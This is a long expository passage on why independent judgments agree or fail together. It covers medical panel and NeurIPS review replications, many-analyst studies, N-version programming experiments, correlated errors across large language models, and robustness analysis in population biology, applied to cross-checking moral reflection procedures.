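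Shekelle and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, convened three nine-member panels on treatments that restore blood flow to the heart and three more on hysterectomy, and had panels on the same treatment rate the same cases separately. Pairs of heart panels agreed on whether treatment would be inappropriate in 94% to 96% of cases, and pairs of hysterectomy panels in 70% to 88%. The heart panels agreed only slightly more often than chance, because panels that gave the verdict "inappropriate" equally rarely, but at random, would have agreed about 90% of the time. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the ratings to real patients, the share of treatments classed as inappropriate could double depending on which panel had done the rating. The organisers had chosen all the panels in the same way, so these differences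 came from which doctors were on each panel and how their discussions went.

Two larger experiments took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where committees of experts decide which papers to accept. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014, when they organised the conference, and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%).

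*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. They disagreed on 203 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

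The rate of disagreement can also be low when choices are close to random. Suppose the 2021 committees had accepted only the papers they chose for special presentation. One would have accepted 29 and the other 25, and they would have disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers, about 5%. But they would have shared only three acceptances, and committees choosing at random would have disagreed only slightly more often. A cross-check would have the same problem if nearly every question on its list had an obvious answer.

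Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap partly to uncertainty about which papers reviewers were supposed to flag.

### How many of the splits were mistakes

If every paper had one correct verdict, a 23% disagreement rate would mean the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. After releasing the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed the senior reviewers of split papers what the other committee had written and asked why the decisions differed. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, however, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they say the other committee had been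 right.

About half of the splits were false alarms, according to the reviewers who chose to reply afterwards. The organisers also had a record made at the time, because senior reviewers could mark a decision, when entering it, as one that might have gone the other way. Treating those near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%, which removes about 30% of the splits. By contrast, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

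The 45% who stood by their decision are harder to interpret. Each may have been right that the other committee had made a mistake, or the two committees may have valued different things. Comparing both committees' explanations would help, but both responded for only 18 papers.

Some splits clearly involved mistakes. One committee would find an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar, which the other had missed. The organisers had decided to accept any paper that either committee recommended unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four on that ground, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Four out of 203 is only 2%, but this is a minimum, since a committee could also miss a lesser flaw or reject a good paper for a bad reason.

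Cortes and Lawrence analyzed the 2014 splits statistically, dividing each reviewer's score into three parts: a judgment of the paper that all its reviewers shared, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation. In a simulated conference where personal opinion was the only source of disagreement, a second committee accepted about 63% of the first committee's choices. The real figure was about 50%, and the difference is within the statistical error for such a small sample.

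This model classifies any view that one reviewer holds and the others don't as personal opinion, even if it isn't a matter of taste. If only one reviewer notices that a proof is wrong, that reviewer will give an unusually low score, and the model will classify the difference as subjective. The even split between shared and personal judgment therefore does not mean that half of the variation was legitimate.

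### Teams that chose their own method

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), the best-known experiment of this kind, asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same data on 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency in that direction and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams had commented on one another's methods before submitting their final answers, so they were less isolated than teams in a cross-check should be.

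Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. No two teams processed the data in the same way. The share of teams answering yes was 84% on one question, 6% on three others, and between 21% and 37% on the remaining five. On average, two teams picked at random would disagree on about 29% of the questions.

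Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it.

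Organisers may have picked these questions partly because they expected them to be contentious. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test. The researchers took a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified by field and other characteristics, chose one claim from each and had at least five people reanalyse the data separately. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts who disagreed usually differed over whether there was enough evidence of an effect, rather than over its direction. Every reanalyst supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

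### Expertise, prior opinions and coding errors

Three studies found little evidence that differences in analysts' competence explained why their results differed. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the spread in the football estimates. Breznau and colleagues found no significant relation between expertise and results. Aczel and colleagues saw no clear pattern either, but nearly all of their analysts rated themselves towards the expert end of the scale, so a pattern would have been hard to detect.

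Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 epidemiology experiment with several analysts, cites later work on the football data in which analyses gave more similar results when peers had more confidence in them. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports that experience mattered in a brain-imaging technique that uses light. General expertise may be too crude a measure, since a professor of sociology can be new to the statistical model that a particular dataset requires.

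Researchers' prior opinions explained surprisingly little of the spread in results in either experiment. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the football analysts what they believed about the hypothesis, and Breznau and colleagues asked their researchers about both the hypothesis and immigration itself. Breznau and colleagues had promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, regardless of their findings, which removed one common reason to prefer a particular result. People with more at stake might behave differently.

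Breznau and colleagues reran every team's code and told teams about coding errors and about mismatches between the model a team had described and the one it had run. Some results and conclusions changed as a result. They don't report how much of the original spread this removed, but the 89 conclusions still differed after the corrections. Every team could also revise its answer after seeing the others' results, but none chose to.

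### Differences with no identified cause

Breznau and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to explain the remaining differences. They examined 1,261 statistical models from the teams and listed 166 decisions that distinguished them, such as which countries to include and how to measure support for a policy. They tested how well the 107 most common decisions predicted the results. Together, design choices and the researchers' characteristics explained 4.8% of the variation in the numerical estimates and about 20% of the variation in the teams' overall conclusions. They attribute the remainder to idiosyncratic decisions so small that researchers often don't notice making them.

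Much of the unexplained 95.2% could still have had causes that investigators would find by changing one team's analysis into another's, one step at a time. Breznau and colleagues also had a computer generate results from 2,304 combinations of known decisions. All the variation in these results came from those decisions, yet a formula based on 23 decisions explained only about 16% of it, probably because decisions interact. Leaving out a country may matter a great deal with one measure of immigration and hardly at all with another, and a formula that mostly adds up the average effect of each decision will miss this.

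The brain-imaging experiment shows what a cross-check can miss if it records only final answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues collected each team's statistical map of the brain as well as its yes-or-no answers. Teams with very similar maps sometimes gave opposite answers, so their disagreement arose late, when they decided how strong a signal should count as a yes. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that the experiment's organisers attributed the disagreement partly to differences in software and in methods of correcting for multiple tests. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

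Some of the choices that organisers described as defensible may be mistakes that the field hasn't yet learned to recognise. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in several of these experiments.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

Critics have argued that experiments like these exaggerate disagreement because the teams were not all answering the same question. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, sociologists who reanalysed the football data identified four interpretations of the question among the 29 teams. Some teams asked only whether dark-skinned players received more red cards. Most asked whether referees were biased, which requires allowing for other differences between players, such as their position on the field. A few looked for whatever best predicted red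 cards, and others used the project to try unusual methods.

The sociologists then limited the question to bias and ran 486 reasonable models. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams, and the median hardly changed. This simulation leaves out coding errors, and the sociologists decided which models were reasonable. But the results of the ten real teams that had clearly investigated bias also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

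Clarifying the question did much less to produce agreement on the yes-or-no answer. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a statistically significant result, compared with 69% of the original teams. The estimates had moved much closer together, but many were still near the threshold for significance, so small differences could change the answer. The sociologists also doubted that the consistent answer was correct, because the data did not record things like how many minutes each player had spent on the field.

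The immigration experiment drew similar criticism. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, noted that teams could choose from at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects as different as jobs and housing. Engzell regarded these as several hypotheses and thought it would be remarkable if the results had not varied. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total but argued that this was still enough for teams to reach conflicting conclusions.

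Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, objected to how Breznau and colleagues had measured disagreement. Ninety percent of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 in standardized units, so nearly all the teams had found that immigration made very little difference. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, accepted the point about effect sizes but noted that many teams had still concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Both sides have a case, because the estimates were close together but the researchers drew opposite conclusions from them.

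The critics are probably right that vague questions produced much of the numerical spread in the football experiment. It is less clear how far this holds elsewhere, and Breznau and Rinke conceded that nobody yet had the evidence to say how much sharper questions would reduce disagreement. The organisers of the experiment on 100 published claims excluded any claim too ambiguous to match to a single statistical test, but a quarter of the reanalyses still failed to support the original conclusion. Aczel and colleagues consider ambiguity a plausible contributor even there, but could not test this. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that teams also obtained different results from simulated brain scans, even though the organisers had limited the teams' choices.

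### What carries over to reflection procedures

Two committees of one conference disagreed on 23% of papers even though they followed the same rules, so a 23% disagreement rate between an assembly and some other procedure might be no more than the assembly's own variation. To find out, the organisers of a cross-check would need to run the assembly several times with different members. It would also help to copy the 2021 conference and have the participants in each procedure mark, before anyone compares answers, which of their verdicts could easily have gone the other way.

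The experiments also suggest that investigators should not rely on the participants to say who was wrong. Only 7% of responses from the NeurIPS reviewers favoured the other committee, and no immigration team volunteered that it had changed its mind. Most of the known mistakes came to light when someone found a specific flaw, such as a bad proof or a line of code that didn't do what its author intended. A second team might likewise find an invalid step in an argument about whether adding a happy life makes the world better, but such an argument has no code to rerun, and a hidden assumption in it may be much harder to recognise as a mistake.

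The proportions don't transfer to reflection procedures. The reviewers were volunteers reading papers to a deadline, and a reasoner with unlimited time would presumably miss fewer bad proofs, so a larger share of the remaining disagreements would come from judgment calls. On the other hand, the groups in each experiment had much in common. The research teams shared a dataset and broadly similar training, while reflection procedures may begin from different ideas of what good reasoning is. Even small groups can share habits. In the epidemiology experiment, the only two analysts who chose a particular type of statistical model worked at the same institute.

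The cases differ most in the kind of question being asked. Either referees are biased against dark-skinned players or they aren't, so if two teams disagree, one of them is wrong, even if both made only defensible choices. Whether a conference should accept a paper is more like a question of value, because it involves weighing originality against rigour, and reviewers often said that either verdict would have been acceptable. Medical panels also weigh risks against benefits, but they do so within a profession that largely agrees about what medicine is for. Parallel citizens' juries on a contested moral question would be a closer test, particularly if jurors had to record their reasons for each verdict before learning what the other juries had decided.

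## Why independently built designs fail on the same cases

Comparing two procedures cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Software engineers have studied this problem since the late 1970s, when some of them proposed making programs safer by writing several versions of each. Unlike designers of reflection procedures, they could usually find out afterwards which answers were wrong.

### N-version programming

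In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The system usually adopts the majority's answer if there are three or more versions, and if there are only two, a disagreement can serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that used disagreement as an alarm. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

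Some engineers also hoped that a second version would reduce the work of testing. They would run both versions on many inputs and treat every matching output as correct, so nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. A cross-check of reflection procedures relies on much the same reasoning.

The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate work would make similar errors unlikely. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work alone.

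### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked students in advanced computer science classes to write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each completed a version. They could consult any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another.

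Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

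Programmers working 3,000 miles apart still wrote versions that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 71 inputs, and two of the California versions failed on all 71. Another pair, one from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

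Knight and Leveson considered three explanations for the large share of common faults. The specification might have been flawed, but they thought this unlikely because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone. Or compilers and testing may have caught the unusual mistakes and left the common ones. Likewise, if designers of reflection procedures remove whatever looks strange to them, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that other designers would also miss.

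Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a later analysis of the same programs found versions that sometimes failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The programmers had made different mistakes, but certain inputs led each program down a path that computed the wrong thing. Two reflection procedures could similarly reach the same wrong answer about the happy life through different errors, and investigators who compared their arguments would not find a common mistake.

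Redundancy still helped. On average, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, based on the published failure counts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

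### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that a better development process would have produced a different result. They cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers had not reported how often this happened. A NASA-led group that included one of Knight and Leveson's critics did collect such data, from 20 programs, and also found that failures were not independent.

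The critics also called the students' programs poor and their testing inadequate. But the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA tests may have been chosen for their difficulty. The 200 acceptance tests were in addition to the students' own testing. In another study, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail on the same inputs. The people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

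Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and the UCLA specification was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

An objection to how Knight and Leveson counted joint failures matters more for a cross-check. They counted one whenever two versions failed on the same input, but one of the critics argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed. That is a good reply for an interceptor, but a cross-check is supposed to stop and raise an alarm when answers differ, so some of the 1,255 joint failures might have triggered an alarm. On a yes-or-no question,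 however, two wrong answers always match, so they would not trigger one.

Most of the programmers in the experiment had little professional experience, the programs were short, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that engineers should not assume that independently written programs fail independently.

Engineers also cannot easily establish independence by testing. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the chance that a majority fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To narrow the range, engineers would have to measure extremely rare joint failures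 directly, which would take an impractical amount of testing.

### When some cases are harder than others

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why even perfectly separate work leads to joint failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on case x. Two teams that work separately will both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

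Independence predicts only the first term, (mean θ)². The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, so it is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given case, is 0.5 on a tenth of cases and 0 on the rest. The average version then fails on 5% of cases. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, ten times as many. The difference, 2.25 percentage points, is the variance of θ.

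This can happen even if the teams never communicate. On any given hard case, one team's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But someone who doesn't know which cases are hard can infer from one version's failure that the case is hard, because only hard cases cause failures. The chance that the second version also fails then rises from 5% to 50%.

The same average failure rate can produce very different results in a cross-check of yes-or-no answers:

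| Difficulty | Each version fails | Both fail | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 on every case | 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| θ = 0.5 on a tenth of cases | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| θ = 1 on a twentieth of cases | 5% | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, every team fails on the same cases, so hiring more teams would never expose the errors. In the middle row, more teams help, but less than they would if failures were independent. Three versions all fail together on 1.25% of cases, a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

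In this model, the difficulty of a case depends partly on the people and their methods, because θ(x) depends on which versions people would be likely to write. A different education might make a hard case easy. Littlewood and colleagues note that the model is not much use for estimating the reliability of a particular system, because finding θ for even one case would take a large number of separately written programs. The result is also an average over all the pairs that teams might write, so one particular pair could have no failures in common.

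### Choosing methods that find different cases hard

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Let θA(x) be the chance that a version written with method A fails on case x, and θB(x) the chance for method B. Then

P(both fail) = (mean θA) × (mean θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the methods are identical, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

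Suppose each method has a θ of 0.5 on a tenth of cases and 0 elsewhere. If both have the same hard cases, they fail together 2.5% of the time. If they share half of their hard cases, they fail together 1.25% of the time. If they share only a tenth, the rate is 0.25%, the same as for independent failures. If they share none, they never fail together, and the covariance is −0.25 percentage points. Deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

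There is little evidence that the difficulties of different designs are negatively correlated in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the difficulties of two groups of programs in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

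A different method can also be a worse one. Suppose A fails only on the tenth of cases it finds hard, and on half of those. B fails on 60% of those hard cases and 90% of the cases A finds easy. Although their weaknesses are quite different, A and B fail together on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of cases. Two versions written with method A would fail together on only 2.5%. A deliberately eccentric reflection procedure could make a cross-check worse in the same way, and its own mistakes would also set off many alarms.

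Littlewood and Miller proved that when there are fewer methods than versions, and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best choice is to spread the versions among them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1. This holds for systems in which one correct version is enough to prevent a failure. It need not hold for majority votes, which mixing methods can make less reliable. A cross-check is closer to the first kind of system, because one procedure that disagrees with the others is enough to raise an alarm.

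### Moral questions that are hard for every procedure

Some moral questions may be hard for any procedure that people would design. The answer might depend on the difference between a billion lives and a trillion, which nobody can picture, or on what life is like for a mind very unlike a human one. A fully informed individual, a reasoner seeking reflective equilibrium and a deliberating assembly would all face these difficulties, even if people designed the three procedures separately.

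Suppose that all 100 questions on the list have right answers, that 90 are easy, and that a newly designed procedure has a 50% chance of error on each of the other ten. On average, two procedures will agree on 95 questions and disagree on five. Only 2.5 of the 95 agreed answers, or 2.6%, will be wrong, but all of those errors will be among the five hard questions on which the procedures agree. Half of the agreed answers to hard questions will therefore be wrong, the same error rate as for one procedure alone.

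Agreement can even count against an answer. If a question misleads 70% of the procedures that people would design, two of them will both be wrong 49% of the time and both right 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 84% of cases. Since nobody has a list of such questions, investigators could easily mistake agreement on one for confirmation.

In the example, A and B disagree only on hard questions, so if they disagree about several cases with enormous populations, their agreement about similar cases deserves less trust. Reasoners in each procedure could also report which questions they found hard, before seeing the other answers. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. But such reports would miss mistakes on questions that seem easy. A programmer who forgot about the angle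 of 180 degrees presumably didn't notice any difficulty with it.

Designers applying Littlewood and Miller's result would look for procedures with different weaknesses. A procedure that works from explicit principles might handle very large numbers better, while one that relies on judgments about cases might be better at detecting when a principle has absurd consequences. These guesses are plausible but untested. Designers would need to choose procedures by which questions they get wrong, because procedures that look different can still fail on the same ones.

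### What separate specifications add

All the teams in an N-version project work from the same specification, so they inherit its flaws. If the specification gives the wrong launch threshold, every team that follows it correctly will write a program that uses that threshold, and the outputs will match. Comparing the programs can reveal mistakes in implementing the specification, but not mistakes in the specification itself.

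In the cross-check, each team writes its own specification. A mistaken stopping rule in A's specification need not appear in B's, so it can show up as a divergence. Software engineers have tried a similar approach. According to Knight and Leveson, Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then checked them mathematically for consistency before programming began. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson regarded their independence as merely syntactic. If one philosopher wrote three reflection procedures in the vocabularies of different traditions, they would have the same weakness.

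Separate specifications must still share something, because the teams need to be working on the same problem. In software, the shared part is a statement of what the system has to do. In a cross-check, it includes the list of questions, their wording, and some idea of what would count as considered judgment. If the commission assumes that only people now alive have interests worth considering, three specifications could all adopt that assumption even if their authors never met.

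Isolating teams can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using separately written software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to find such errors. As a compromise, Knight and Leveson answered programmers' questions by email, and sent the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification. The organisers of a cross-check could do the same with questions about wording while keeping each team's design secret.

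### Shared errors among AI models

Several proposals use AI to run the reflection or advise the people doing it. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate what people want, and Gloor's adviser would explain the philosophical options. If the teams behind A, B and C all used AI to estimate what their procedures would conclude, the models' errors could affect all three estimates. The teams might try to avoid this by using models from different developers.

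Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, the rate was about 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models tested on another set, where questions usually had ten options, the average rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

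For the 349 models, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised agreement in errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6 points. Estimated agreement was still about 40% for models that shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

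similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random using the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would produce. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In this simple case, the measure equals the correlation between their errors.

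Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty was not the main reason. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that switching to Mamba, a different type of architecture, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

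Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a few problems seem to have had a θ close to 1. Some of the 17 could also be errors in the answer key, which would cause every model to be marked wrong even if some had answered correctly.

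Shared errors do more damage to a majority vote than to an alarm triggered by any disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so such an alarm would have missed wrong answers on at most 1.6%. It would also have gone off on many questions that the majority answered correctly.

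Models may also resemble one another more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Programs that AI has written many times over

AI has made it easier to repeat the old software experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five AI coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of these 48 versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently.

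Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller when the points form a long, flat triangle. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in versions from several of the coding systems. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

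Voting helped here too. On average, a majority vote of three versions failed on 131 inputs in a million, compared with 387 for a single version, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. But when two versions in a group had the same mistake about circles, they could outvote a correct third version. A cross-check would have reported the disagreement.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks by having 12 models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept, 72% did. Asking a model for an unconventional or creative solution made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. Changing the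 programming language made only a moderate difference, and changing the model helped more.

### How much a different developer helps

Four of these studies compared models or programs from the same source with ones from different sources:

| Study and measure | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: correlation between errors, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: correlation between errors, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
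| Gorbett and colleagues: correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims that both models accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Ron and colleagues: pairs of faulty programs that fail on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |
| Nogueira and colleagues: share of the possible gain from voting that three programs achieve | 27% | 44% |

"Source" means the developer for Chen, the model family for *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), the coding system for Ron and colleagues, and the individual model for Nogueira and colleagues. The possible gain from voting is how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent. In every row, using different sources helps, but a large overlap remains.

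Gorbett and colleagues' two rows show why a lower correlation may do little to reduce joint error. They tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to judge each statement from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation by more than a quarter, but the share of false statements accepted for both models fell by less than one percentage point. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error also depends on each model's error rate, which varied so much that the joint error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team choosing a second model would often gain more from picking one with a lower error rate than from picking one by a different developer.

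Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share a false belief. In the models' text answers, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A cross-check could similarly ask each procedure whether adding a happy life makes the world better and, separately, whether it leaves the world no better.

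None of these studies focused on moral questions, and newer models have overtaken many of the ones they used. The trend that Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect better models to err more independently. Having people deliberate without AI advice would change the method more than switching developers would, but these studies did not measure how closely people's errors match the models' errors.

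## What agreement proves when procedures share assumptions

A cross-check finds no sign of error when procedures A, B and C all answer that adding a happy life makes the world better. The procedures might agree because the answer is right, but they might also all rely on the same mistaken assumption, even though the teams worked separately and the designs look very different. Scientists face a similar problem when several simplified models of one system give the same result, and philosophers of science have long argued about what such agreement proves.

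### Agreement between false models

Population biologists can't describe an ecosystem exactly, so all their models contain simplifications they know to be false. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested building several models that share a biological core but simplify different things. He called a result robust if it follows from all of them, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Such a result probably comes from the shared core and not from any one simplification.

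Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with predators and prey. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b measures how efficiently they turn prey into offspring:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

On average there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and there are relatively more prey. Biologists call this the Volterra principle. Adding a limit K on the prey population removes the model's endless regular cycles and changes the ratio to rb/m − r/(aK), but a pesticide still lowers it. The principle also survives a limit on how much each predator can eat.

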